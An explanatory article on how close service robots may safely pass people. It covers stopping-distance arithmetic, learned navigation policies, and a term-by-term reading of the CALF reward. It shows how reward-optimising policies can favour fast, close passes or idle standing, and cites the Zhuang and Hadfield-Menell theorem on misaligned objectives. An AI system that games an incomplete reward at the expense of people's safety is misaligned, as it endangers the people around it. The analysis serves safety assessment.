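# Why a robot that is best at its task can be unsafe near people: clearance and stopping distance in service robots

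## Service robots, the distances they must keep, and how they are scored

A service robot does useful jobs for people outside industrial production, such as delivery, cleaning, guiding or household help. It works among people who have no training and wear no protection, so anyone who builds or approves one needs to know how close it may come to a person and how fast it may be moving at that distance.

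A hypothetical but ordinary delivery robot drives along a hospital corridor at 1 m/s, needs 0.80 m to stop, and passes patients with 0.40 m to spare. It reaches every ward on time and touches nobody, so its delivery log looks perfect. But if a patient steps sideways into its path just as it draws level, braking cannot prevent a collision, because the robot has less than 0.80 m left to stop in.

Diligent Robotics (2026) began rolling out Moxi 2.0, a hospital delivery robot, in August 2026, after five years of operating the earlier model in more than 25 hospitals. Its chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, said the first generation often had to move conservatively in crowded hallways, and that the new one can move with more confidence without compromising safety. Children's Hospital Los Angeles counts more than 40,000 Moxi deliveries and 16,000 hours of saved staff time. These figures are useful to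 a hospital manager, but they don't include how close the robots came to people, which a safety assessor would need to know.

### The robots and their speeds

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* covers personal, professional and commercial robots, but not industrial or medical ones. It is the final draft of a standard that will replace the 2014 edition.

Indoor robots tend to be slow. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) describes a parcel robot that Woven by Toyota built for apartment hallways. It is 65 cm wide and 113 cm long, and it normally travels at 0.4 m/s. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022), Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, passed walking volunteers at 0.35 m/s. BSAI's *Datasheet W3 2.0* lists a mass of 48 kg and a top speed of 0.8 m/s for an indoor delivery robot with shelves.

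Transport platforms are heavier and faster. Mobile Industrial Robots lists its MiR250 at 94 kg, with a payload of up to 250 kg and a top speed of 2.0 m/s. Hospitals can also adapt commercial platforms. *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Modular Mobile Robot* (Dei, Gandah and colleagues, 2026) reports joining an off-the-shelf mobile robot to an unpowered cart and piloting the pair in three European hospital settings.

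The spread is even wider outdoors. Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot* records a mass of 25 kg for one of the small six-wheeled robots that carry food along pavements. Wevolver's *Starship Technologies* gives a total of 35 kg with a maximum load of 10 kg, which would fit the same robot when full, and a top speed of 6 km/h (1.7 m/s). New Atlas reported that Serve Robotics' third-generation pavement robot can reach 11 mph (4.9 m/s), while the company's own *Safety & Privacy* page puts its robots at walking speed. These can both be true, because the software may hold a robot below the speed its motor can reach, but an assessor has to know which speed the distance calculation uses.

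A robot's mass matters mainly in a collision. A fully loaded MiR250 at top speed has about 690 joules of kinetic energy, about 14 times as much as a fully loaded Starship robot at its top speed. The same arithmetic applies to cleaning, guide and household robots that drive on wheels.

### From sensor to motors

A mobile robot repeats one cycle several times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings, software turns the measurements into a speed command, and motor controllers drive the wheels to match it.

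The robot in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) has a laser scanner at ankle height. In simulation, the scanner measures the distance to the nearest object in 216 directions, out to 12 m. The software uses the last three scans, because a single scan doesn't show movement, along with the position of the goal and the robot's current speed. Every 0.15 s it outputs a forward speed and a turning rate.

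Designs differ most in the middle of this chain. With a hand-written planner, engineers split the work into parts they can inspect one by one. The Toyota hallway robot uses hand-written planning rules, but its detector is a trained network that locates people from camera images and laser points. A filter keeps track of them when the detector briefly misses them. A route planner then searches a map for the path with the lowest total penalty. Finally, a local planner called the dynamic window approach scores the speed commands the robot could physically carry out next and selects the best one.

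A learned policy can replace nearly all of that. The network of Vaglio and colleagues converts laser scans directly into speed commands, with no separate step that detects or tracks people. This saves much engineering work and removes a component that can fail. But the distance to keep from a person isn't written anywhere in the program, so nobody can look it up or change it. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, add that standard learned methods lack formal stability proofs because these need an explicit mathematical structure that a large network doesn't have. Developers have to rely on experiments instead, which never cover every situation.

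Mixed designs are common sense, and at least one operator, Serve, uses one. Its robots combine learned perception with a rule-based layer that keeps them within fixed limits, according to *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* by Streeter (2026), the company's head of safety. A layer of this kind between the policy and the motors is called a safety filter.

### Policy, run and reward

A policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. In a learned policy, this rule is a neural network, in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers that are set by trial and error during training.

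In each trial, or run, the robot starts somewhere, receives a goal, and continues until it arrives, hits something or runs out of time. At every step, a program calculates a number called the reward, using a formula the developers wrote beforehand. Training then adjusts the network that controls the robot so that actions that led to a higher total reward over the run become more likely. After enough runs, the network produces behaviour that scores well.

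The formula of Vaglio and colleagues adds reward for progress towards the goal and for speed, and subtracts a little for every time step. It subtracts more when the robot comes within 0.5 m of a person's centre, and more again if the robot is moving fast. It also subtracts 50 points for driving into a person who was in view ahead and 30 for hitting a wall. The developers chose these weights by trial and error during training. Their best policy needed more than 50 million steps, which at 0.15 s each is nearly three months of continuous driving. A simulator on one consumer graphics card completed the training in 41 minutes. Nobody could run that many early, clumsy attempts among real people, so most figures for learned policies come from simulation.

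A task-optimal policy achieves the highest possible score under the reward it was given. If the developers left clearance out of that reward, the policy may keep a wide gap or a tiny one, whichever scores better.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

Clearance is the gap between the nearest surfaces of the robot and the person. Many studies instead measure the distance between the two centres, but in the Pepper trials, 80 cm between centres left only about 36 cm of clearance. A scanner at ankle height can also overestimate clearance because it detects the shin, while the shoe extends 20 to 30 cm further forward, below the beam.

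Stopping distance is how far the robot travels between the moment a stop becomes necessary and standstill. For a robot that brakes evenly in a straight line, it is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. Reaction time runs from the moment a person becomes detectable to the moment braking starts, so it includes sensing, computing and the delay in the brakes or motors. During that time the robot keeps its full speed and covers v·t. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives v²/(2a).

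A robot that takes 0.3 s to react and brakes at 1.0 m/s² needs 0.80 m to stop from 1 m/s. It covers 0.30 m before it brakes and 0.50 m while braking. At 2 m/s, those distances rise to 0.60 m and 2.00 m, so it needs 2.60 m to stop, more than three times as far.

The figures in the table are calculated, not measured, using the same two assumed values for the robots above. A real assessment needs each robot's own reaction time and braking rate.

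| Robot | Speed (m/s) | Before braking (m) | While braking (m) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper, in the passing trials | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Toyota hallway robot, normal speed | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| W3 indoor delivery robot, top speed | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Starship pavement robot, top speed | 1.67 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 1.89 |
| MiR250 transport platform, top speed | 2.0 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
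| Serve third-generation robot, top speed | 4.9 | 1.47 | 12.0 | 13.5 |

The last row shows how much stopping distance depends on the brakes. Streeter gives the design braking rate of Serve's robots as roughly 0.5 g, about 4.9 m/s², and at that rate the 13.5 m falls to 3.9 m. Reaction time also matters, because with a control cycle of 0.15 s, half of the assumed 0.3 s can pass before the software receives a scan with the person in it.

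The formula also leaves out any movement by the person. Someone walking towards the robot closes part of the gap, so the distance has to be longer.

### Contact, stopping and comfort

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu separate objective safety, which means avoiding collisions, from subjective safety, which means that people feel safe. This division is too coarse for a robot that needs room to brake, because a gap that prevents contact now may be too small for the robot to avoid a collision a second later.

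Any clearance above zero avoids contact, but the gap a robot needs to stop is longer and grows with speed. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, notes that a robot may still be some distance from an obstacle and already be unable to avoid it, because of its speed, its orientation or the obstacle's own movement. When a robot drives past someone, a side gap shorter than the stopping distance need not end in a collision, as long as both keep to their paths. Safety then depends on the person not stepping in front of the robot, which cannot be assumed of a confused patient or a child.

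To learn what gap people find comfortable, Neggers and colleagues had 32 people walk past a Pepper robot at nine distances and rate their comfort out of seven. Comfort rose with distance, with no sharp threshold. The 36 cm of free space mentioned above corresponded to a rating of six, a cutoff the researchers say they chose arbitrarily. In a second experiment, with a wheeled industrial robot moving at up to 1.7 m/s, people were generally less comfortable at higher speeds.

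Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, tested faster passes, with 32 volunteers meeting a robot head-on in a hallway 3.2 m wide. Comfort rose steeply as distance increased to about 0.5 m, then levelled off. The mean rating fell from 4.04 out of five at 1.4 m/s to 3.56 at 2.8 m/s. The volunteers were between 23 and 41 years old and most already knew mobile robots, so patients on a ward might well want more room.

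With the braking values above, a comfort distance of half a metre works as a safety distance only at speeds up to about 0.74 m/s. Pepper, at 0.35 m/s, could stop well within it. A robot at 1.4 m/s needs 1.40 m, nearly three times the distance at which comfort levelled off.

People also do not step aside far enough to make up the difference. Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots*, analysed recordings of robots among real crowds. In Lausanne, where the robot carried a rider and reached about 1.3 m/s, pedestrians in sparse crowds left roughly 0.39 m more clearance for every extra metre per second. Between 0.5 and 1.3 m/s, clearance therefore grows by about 0.3 m, while the stopping distance, with the same assumed braking, grows by almost a metre. In dense crowds, people added only half as much clearance.

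### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate is the share of runs in which the robot completes its task, as the study defines completion. In a hospital, completion may mean only that the medicine arrived, so a run could count as a success even if the robot brushed against someone on the way.

Vaglio and colleagues define success more strictly. A collision ends the run, so collisions lower the success rate. Their best learned policy reached the goal in 95.1% of simulated test runs. The dynamic window approach, a hand-written planner, reached it in 77.7%, mostly because it ran out of time in a fifth of its runs. But the learned policy drove into a person or a fixed obstacle in 3.3% of runs, compared with 0.9% for the planner. Ranking the two by success rate alone would favor the one that collided more than three times as often.

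That 95.1% does not account for stopping or comfort. Clearance is reported separately, and the smallest gap in each run, measured from the edge of the shoe to the edge of the robot, averaged 0.38 m. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 1.0 m/s², a robot can stop within 0.38 m from about 0.6 m/s. The speed limit in these tests varied from 0.2 to 2.0 m/s, and the average gap does not show how fast the robot was moving when it came closest. To find out, an evaluator has to log clearance and speed together at every step and mark a margin violation whenever the gap is smaller than the distance required at that speed, even if the robot hits no one.

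## Why the best-scoring policy can pass too close and too fast

A learned policy keeps the distance from people that earned it the most reward in training, so the reward formula is the first thing to read when a robot passes people closely. Vaglio and colleagues published the formula for the robot with the ankle-height scanner, whose policy they call CALF and whose simulator they call LegNav. The reward is carefully designed, with two terms that concern people before any contact happens, but it still scores some fast, close passes higher than slow ones.

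### The reward, term by term

Most of the terms apply at every 0.15 s step, and the last five apply once, when the run ends. The "yielding zone" is a 90° sector in front of the robot, extending 1.5 m from its centre.

| Term | When it applies | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | The robot gets nearer to its goal | Positive, in proportion to the distance gained |
| Time | Every step | −0.02 |
| Speed | The robot drives forward and the yielding zone is empty | Up to +0.02, at top speed |
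| Heading | The robot drives towards the goal | Up to +0.005 |
| Smoothness | The turning rate changes | −0.5 for each rad/s of change |
| Comfort | A person's centre is within 0.5 m of the robot's centre | Up to −0.15 at a crawl, −0.30 at top speed |
| Yielding, stopped | A person is in the zone and the robot moves at 0.1 m/s or less | Up to +0.10 |
| Yielding, moving | A person is in the zone and the robot moves faster than that | Up to −0.10 times the speed in m/s |
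| Arrival | The robot reaches the goal | The largest positive reward |
| Collision with a person ahead | The robot drives into someone in the zone | −50 |
| Collision with an object | The robot hits a wall or obstacle | −30 |
| Timeout | 500 steps (75 s) pass | −9 |
| Other contact with a person | The robot was almost still, or the person was outside the zone | −3.5 |

At top speed, the time and speed terms in the reward cancel, while a robot that stands still loses 0.02 points per step. Developers have a reason to reward speed, since doing so can help a robot learn the task. In *Socially Integrated Navigation* (2024), all 15 training attempts with a speed reward produced a policy that could complete the task, compared with only one of 15 without it.

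The cancelling also has a benefit, because a wide detour at top speed carries no time penalty. Steering does lose points. A sideways shift with a peak turning rate of 0.2 rad/s loses 0.40 points, but the loss depends on how sharply the robot turns, not how far it moves over. An early, gentle shift that leaves plenty of room therefore loses few points.

The comfort term is weaker than its name suggests, because it penalises the robot only when its centre is within 0.5 m of the person's. The robot has a radius of 0.2 m and the simulated feet are 0.15 m to either side of the body's centre, so a robot beside a person is less than 15 cm from the nearer shoe when the penalty starts. In the hallway trials with volunteers, comfort increased with distance up to about half a metre, then levelled off.

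A fast pass can incur a smaller total penalty than a slow one, even though the penalty per step grows with speed, because the fast pass takes fewer steps. At half the robot's top speed, the penalty per step is three quarters of what it is at top speed, but the pass takes twice as many steps, so the total penalty is 1.5 times as large.

The yielding term has a similar flaw. While the robot moves, the penalty per step is proportional to speed, so it adds up to the same amount over a given stretch of path at any speed. A robot that passes a standing person with 0.55 m between centres loses about 0.14 points on the approach, plus 0.02 for each step with the person in the zone. A slower robot spends more steps there, so the total loss is about 0.37 points at 0.5 m/s but only 0.20 at 2 m/s, and the fast pass scores higher.

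By the time the robot is beside the person, the person has left the zone and is still outside the comfort distance, so the reward does not penalize the robot. The robot is then moving at 2 m/s, less than 0.20 m from the person's nearer shoe, and would need 2.60 m to stop with the braking values assumed earlier. No term in the reward compares the gap with the stopping distance.

### What three seconds of waiting is worth

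Suppose someone is about to cross the robot's path, and the robot can either drive on or wait for 20 steps (3 s). If we leave out the yielding term for now, waiting loses 20 × 0.02 = 0.40 points. It only postpones the speed and heading rewards, because the robot still has the same path to drive afterwards. Hitting the person loses 50 points. Waiting therefore improves the expected score only if it cuts the collision risk by more than 0.40 / 50 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. If driving on adds a risk of one in 200 (0.5 percentage points), the policy scores better by driving on.

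This estimate leaves out three things:

- **The lost goal bonus.** A collision ends the run, so the robot also loses the reward for arriving. If that were worth another 50 points, the threshold would fall to 0.4 percentage points.
- **Discounting.** Training methods usually count later rewards for less. With the same assumed bonus, a discount of 1% per step and a goal 60 steps away, waiting makes the bonus worth about 5 points less. The threshold then rises to about 7 percentage points.
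- **The comfort penalty.** A close pass loses some points even without contact, which lowers the threshold slightly.

Discounting matters most here, but it is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the reward formula. An assessor should ask for the discount factor along with the reward weights.

In the hospital example, a patient steps sideways just as the robot draws level. The patient is outside the 90° sector, so the contact counts as one the robot could not reasonably have anticipated and carries the smallest penalty in the table, 3.5 points. A wait that loses 0.40 points would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of such a contact by more than 11 percentage points. The rule assigns blame fairly, but it gives the policy little reason to slow down beside people.

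The size of the yielding term depends on "urgency", which rises from 0 at the edge of the zone to 1 at the robot's centre. At half urgency, with the person 0.75 m away, a stopped robot earns 0.05 points per step. Over twenty steps it earns 1.00 point, or a net 0.60 after the time penalty, so with this term waiting raises the robot's score even if there is no risk of a collision.

The same reward can therefore give the robot too many points for standing still. When a person is in the zone and closer than 1.2 m, each step spent standing still adds more points than it subtracts, and it adds more the closer the person is. A robot that spent a whole run parked 0.75 m in front of a seated patient would collect 15 points, lose 9 for the timeout, and finish with 6. Moving on scores higher only because the reward for arriving is larger.

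In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) turn this kind of arithmetic into a general test. They compare a safe default, such as leaving a car parked, with a gamble that ends in either a successful trip or a crash. They calculate the crash risk at which both options score equally, then compare it with the risk people would accept. Of nine published rewards for self-driving cars, seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashed halfway than to a car that never left. All nine scored driving at least as high as staying parked, even at the paper's rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

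The CALF reward does better, though not by enough. A robot that never moves loses 19 points, 10 for time and 9 for the timeout. In training, the average reward per run levelled off at 18 to 20 points, while a run that ends in a collision with a person ahead scores somewhere around −40 to −50. Standing still scores better than crashing, but on these rough figures, setting out has a higher expected score than standing still until the risk of a collision passes 55% to 65%, which is more than any hospital would accept.

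Knox and colleagues also asked teams how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight that answered had adjusted them by trial and error until the behaviour looked right. This tuning, which also produced the CALF weights, can remove obvious faults, such as a robot driving in circles, but it can miss a gap that is 30 cm too small because the gap looks fine on a screen.

### Near misses, limits and errors

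The simplest fault is a reward that penalises only collisions. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give their robot 10 points for reaching its goal and 2 for every metre it moves closer, and deduct 20 for a collision. Under those three terms alone, a pass with 2 cm to spare scores the same as one with 2 m. They therefore separately measure how far the robot intrudes on people's current and predicted positions, and limit the total per run.

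If keeping its distance from people slows a robot down, training tends to reduce that distance to whatever minimum the developers set. Yao and colleagues trained versions of their policy with five different limits on intrusion, and the average intrusion always settled close to the limit. When they tripled the limit, the average trip time in simulation fell from 18.5 to 13.0 s. The share of time spent in the way of people's next steps rose from 2.7% to 7.3%, and collisions rose from 2.8% to 6.2%. Success fell only from 97.0% to 93.8%, so a buyer who looked only at success and speed might well choose the most intrusive version.

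Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *NavG* that robots typically pass close to pedestrians to save time, which becomes risky when a robot misjudges a person's speed.

A policy that aims exactly at a limit will often cross it, because the robot's actual clearance varies around its target. Suppose the required clearance is 0.50 m, the robot aims for exactly that, and its actual clearance has a standard deviation of 0.10 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution centered on the target, half of all passes will be closer than 0.50 m. To bring that rate down to 1%, the robot has to aim for about 0.73 m, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the limit. To reach 0.1%, it has to aim for about 0.81 m.

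Will training find that extra margin without help? That depends on the prices. Let each extra metre of clearance cost the policy k points and each violation cost P points. With a margin m beyond the limit and a standard deviation σ, the expected loss is

k·m + P·Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that Φ(−m/σ) is the chance of a violation. The loss is smallest where P/k = σ/φ(m/σ), with φ the height of the normal curve. For a violation rate of 1%, P/k comes to about 3.75 m, which means that one violation must cost as much as 3.75 m of extra clearance. For one in a thousand it must cost as much as 30 m. A developer who sets P by feel is unlikely to land on the right value, and real errors are worse than this model, because a detector that misses a person altogether makes an error far larger than 10 cm.

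Training with realistic errors helps. Zhang and colleagues switched between four sources of information about people during training: perfect positions, positions with added noise, a laser detector and a camera detector. After collisions in training, the policy learned to leave more room when it crossed in front of someone. In simulated scenes with moving people, it reached the goal in 96% of runs, compared with 72% for a planner that minimises travel time, and its successful trips took only 0.3 s longer on average. But the margin it learned suits those detectors, and a robot with a poorer sensor would need a wider margin.

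### People who step out of the way

The fault can also go unnoticed in simulation if the simulated people always make room. A robot that drives straight at them then rarely hits anyone, and training reinforces that behaviour. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a mild form of this in SARL, a widely used learned policy. SARL had learned that people would avoid it, and the people then took longer to reach their goals than the robot did.

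Two studies measured what happens when such a policy meets people who don't make room. Yao and colleagues trained their policy once with simulated people who avoid the robot and once with people who ignore it, then tested each version with both kinds. Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same method in a 12 m square holding 20 people (*Learning When to Adapt*, 2026).

| Study | People in training | Success among people who avoid the robot | Success among people who ignore it |
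|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Avoid the robot | 99.1% | 50.5% |
| Yao and colleagues | Ignore the robot | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| Santjoko and colleagues | Avoid the robot | 99.2% | 59.5% |
| Santjoko and colleagues | Ignore the robot | 100% | 97.2% |

When people ignored the robot, almost every failure was a collision. With people who made room, the policies looked equally good, and in the second study the one trained with cooperative people was also faster, taking 10.7 s per trip instead of 16.2 s. A developer who tested only with cooperative people would therefore pick the policy that collides in four runs out of ten when nobody steps aside. Both studies use the same training method, so they don't show how much performance would drop with other methods, but the cause of the drop is not specific to that method.

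Santjoko and colleagues also ran a real wheeled robot among three virtual pedestrians, one of whom did not react. The policy trained with cooperative people succeeded in 23 of 30 trials. In a separate demonstration with real people following instructions, this policy took a direct route and collided.

The researchers' remedy is to estimate which people are reacting to the robot and drive boldly only near them. The estimator was right 85% of the time in simulation. The resulting policy took 11.0 s among cooperative people, only slightly longer than the bold policy. Among people who ignored the robot, it succeeded in 95.5% of runs and collided in the other 4.5%, compared with a 2.8% collision rate for the policy that never assumes cooperation. It succeeded in all 30 physical trials, but the researchers told the robot which people would react, so those trials did not test the estimator.

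A robot can also ask for room. Nishimura and Yonetani (2020), in *L2B*, gave a simulated robot a beep that makes people within 1 m in front of it move away. Their reward penalises beeping near people, and penalises coming within 0.2 m of them more heavily. The results depend on the crowd:

| People in the crowd | Success without beep | Success with beep | Collisions without beep | Collisions with beep |
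|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.6% | 97.8% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 92.2% | 90.4% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| 15 | 77.8% | 88.0% | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| 20 | 70.0% | 90.6% | 18.4% | 9.4% |

With 15 people, the beeping robot's success rate was ten percentage points higher than the silent one's, but it had nearly twice as many collisions. The silent robot ran out of time in 15.8% of runs and the beeping one almost never did, so some runs that had ended in a harmless delay now reached the goal and others ended in a collision. With 20 people, the beep halved the collisions, so clearing a path isn't always the more dangerous choice. But every simulated person near the robot heard the beep and could move, which is not true of everyone on a ward. The robot also drove at 1 m/s. With the values assumed earlier, it would need 0.80 m to stop from that speed, four times the 0.2 m distance at which the reward begins to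 penalise closeness.

Vaglio and colleagues avoided this problem in training by simulating people who could not see the robot, but the people in their tests saw it and reacted. The CALF results therefore come from a cautiously trained policy among cooperative people, and would probably be somewhat worse among people looking at their phones.

### What the CALF policies did

The tests used six layouts that were not used in training, including an S-shaped corridor and a row of rooms with narrow doorways. Vaglio and colleagues compared three standard training algorithms, PPO, SAC and TQC, with the same network and reward. They also trained a version in a simulator that represents people as discs instead of pairs of moving legs, and tested two hand-written planners, the dynamic window approach and MPPI, which is sampling-based.

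| Method | Success | Collisions with objects or people ahead | Time to goal | Mean smallest distance | Steps stopped when someone was in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALF, PPO | 95.1% | 3.3% | 13.7 s | 0.38 m | 32.4% |
| CALF, SAC | 88.3% | 10.1% | 13.6 s | 0.35 m | 14.8% |
| CALF, TQC | 82.8% | 14.6% | 15.5 s | 0.36 m | 5.2% |
| CALF, PPO, trained on discs | 73.1% | 24.5% | 12.3 s | 0.25 m | 2.9% |
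| Dynamic window approach | 77.7% | 0.9% | 22.3 s | 0.30 m | 64.5% |
| MPPI | 70.1% | 5.5% | 23.5 s | 0.27 m | 48.6% |

The best policy was more than 0.5 m from people in 83.5% of steps. On an average trip of 13.7 s, it therefore spent a little over two seconds within half a metre of someone. It stopped in about a third of the steps in which the reward function rewarded stopping, and in the rest it kept moving with a person close ahead. It hardly ever ran out of time, so the excessive reward for stopping did not make it stand still in front of people indefinitely.

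These results suggest that a fast policy need not pass closer to people. Vaglio and colleagues found similar distances for all three training algorithms and concluded that none of them gains speed by passing closer to people. When they raised the robot's speed limit, the PPO policy did not simply drive at the new limit, and its collision rate stayed near zero. The hand-written planners were the slowest methods in the table, yet they came closer to people than any of the three leg-trained policies.

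The similar distances are weak evidence about the trade-off, though, because all three algorithms trained on the same reward. We would expect similar distances if the reward sets the distance. Testing the trade-off would require several rewards with different penalties for time and closeness, as in the experiment with five intrusion limits, where faster trips came with more intrusion. A larger average distance also doesn't guarantee fewer collisions. The dynamic window approach came closer to people than CALF but had far fewer collisions with people ahead of it or with objects, probably because it was so often standing still when someone was near.

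The reward is only part of the cause. The version trained on discs had the same reward and algorithm as the best policy, yet it was the fastest method in the table, almost never yielded, and collided in a quarter of its runs. The discs it trained on differed in shape from what it encountered in the tests, partly because real shoes stick out below the scanner's beam.

All of these figures come from simulation. Vaglio and colleagues also ran the best policy, without further training, on a small TurtleBot 4 robot among five or six people walking indoors. It drove between its waypoints successfully in several experiments and usually steered around people early, stopping only when they blocked every way past. The trials show that the policy can run on a real robot, but its clearance there is unknown because the paper gives no counts or distances for them.

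### A theorem about incomplete objectives

The same fault can appear in any system that optimises an incomplete goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove this for a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The machine's objective includes only some of the attributes.

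Their first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the machine could use on an attribute in its objective, and its score would rise, so the state was not final.

An omitted attribute's lowest value may be tolerable, so reaching it is not necessarily a disaster. The second theorem covers the harmful case. If changing the world far enough in any direction always leads to something impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, then full optimisation leaves the person's wellbeing below any given level.

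Suppose a delivery robot's reward includes punctuality but omits clearance. If the theorem's assumptions hold for this robot, clearance will shrink to its minimum, which is just short of contact if the reward also penalises collisions.

- **More is always better.** This holds for the first half metre or so of clearance. Beyond the distance needed for stopping and comfort, extra room has little value.
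- **Shared resources.** In a narrow corridor, a robot often has to slow down or wait to leave more room, so clearance costs time. In an empty lobby it costs almost nothing, and the policy has no reason to give it up, or to keep it.
- **A low enough minimum.** Clearance cannot fall below zero, so the unlimited loss of the second theorem does not apply literally. An injury is bad enough for the warning to stand.
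- **Complete optimisation.** Real training stops short of the best possible score. With the CALF reward, SAC levelled off at about 15 points per run while PPO and TQC reached 18 to 20.

The theorem therefore describes which way optimization pushes a policy more than where the policy ends up. It also doesn't apply directly to distance in the CALF reward, because that reward includes it. But the reward omits the relation between distance and speed, which is where the fast pass scored higher in the arithmetic above.

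Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The machine can keep the attributes missing from its objective at their present values while it improves the rest, or people can revise the objective regularly, before optimization has gone far. The first requires developers to know what they have left out. A careful team already does something close to the second when it watches a robot, finds a fault and changes the reward, provided someone is measuring the gaps between the robot and people.

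### When a well-weighted reward is enough

Two papers give good reason to think penalties can work. Some states lead to failure whatever the controller does, such as when a robot is too close and too fast to stop. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that any failure penalty above a certain finite size makes the best-scoring policy avoid these states, as well as failure itself, whenever that is possible. The policy still does its task as well as the safety condition allows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) reaches a similar result by making the penalty so large that even the best run ending in failure scores below the worst safe run.

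So penalizing only contact could in principle teach a robot to respect its stopping distance. The proof by Massiani and colleagues assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that failure follows within a limited time once it becomes unavoidable. If the policy discounts the future heavily, the penalty needed grows exponentially with that time. This growth is a minor problem for a slow robot. From 1 m/s, with the assumed braking values, the robot stops in 1.3 s, or about nine steps. Even at a 5% discount per step, a penalty nine steps away keeps 63% of its weight.

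People are the larger problem because their behaviour varies. If only contact counts as failure and the simulated people never step sideways, a pass at top speed with 5 cm to spare is safe under the proof. The developers have to add the missing behaviour to the simulator or count a margin violation as a failure. Very large penalties can also make a policy explore too little, and a robot that learns mainly from collisions may learn to stay where it is.

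The guarantee also disappears once some risk is allowed, and among people some risk is unavoidable. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a machine that can either stay safe and earn nothing, or take one point and then fail. The permitted risk lets it take the point one time in ten. If the penalty for failing is below 10, the best-scoring policy always takes the point, and above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, all policies score the same, so no penalty makes taking the point one time in ten score better than every other policy. A developer who wants at most one margin violation in a thousand encounters therefore can't get it by adjusting the penalty alone, and has to set that limit separately from the reward.

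## Working out the distance a robot needs from a person

Engineers who put industrial robots next to workers use a method called speed and separation monitoring to work out how much room a robot needs. Sensors track the gap between robot and person, and the robot must begin stopping before the gap falls below the protective separation distance. This is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before contact, allowing for the person's movement and for measurement errors.

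### The formula, term by term

The method began with machines that stay in one place. Suppose a press stands behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when someone reaches through. The curtain has to be far enough away for the press to stop before a hand arrives. ISO 13855, the standard for placing such safeguards, sets that distance at

S = K·T + C

where K is the person's approach speed, T is the time the whole system takes to stop, and C is how far a hand can get past the beams before they detect it.

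A moving robot closes the gap as well. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, describe how a committee on industrial robots extended the formula to cover this. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, write the extended version as

S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + v_r²/(2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r

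The first term is the distance the person walks at speed v_h during the robot's reaction time T_r and its braking time T_s = v_r/a. The formula assumes they keep walking towards the robot until it stops, because they may not have seen it. The next two terms are the robot's own stopping distance, as calculated earlier. C is the intrusion allowance, for an arm or hand that is ahead of the part of the body the sensor detects. Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the possible error in the robot's.

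The table uses the same assumed values as before, a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 1.0 m/s², with a person approaching at 1.6 m/s. It leaves out the three allowances.

| Robot speed (m/s) | Person's movement (m) | Robot before braking (m) | Robot while braking (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 1.56 |
| 1.0 | 2.08 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.88 |
| 1.5 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.13 | 4.46 |

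When the robot moves at 1 m/s, the person's walking accounts for 72% of the distance needed. Better brakes shorten both the robot's stopping distance and the distance the person can walk before it stops. Doubling the braking rate to 2.0 m/s² shortens the total by 1.05 m, of which 0.80 m comes from the person's shorter walk.

The person's speed matters just as much. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13855 fixes this speed, K, at 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. For a robot moving at 1 m/s, a child running at 3 m/s would raise the required distance from 2.88 m to 4.70 m. The draft rules that Szabo and colleagues tested also allowed a system to use the person's measured speed, which reduces the distance to 0.80 m for someone standing still. That is risky in a corridor, because the robot needs 1.3 s to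 stop and a standing person can start walking in less time than that.

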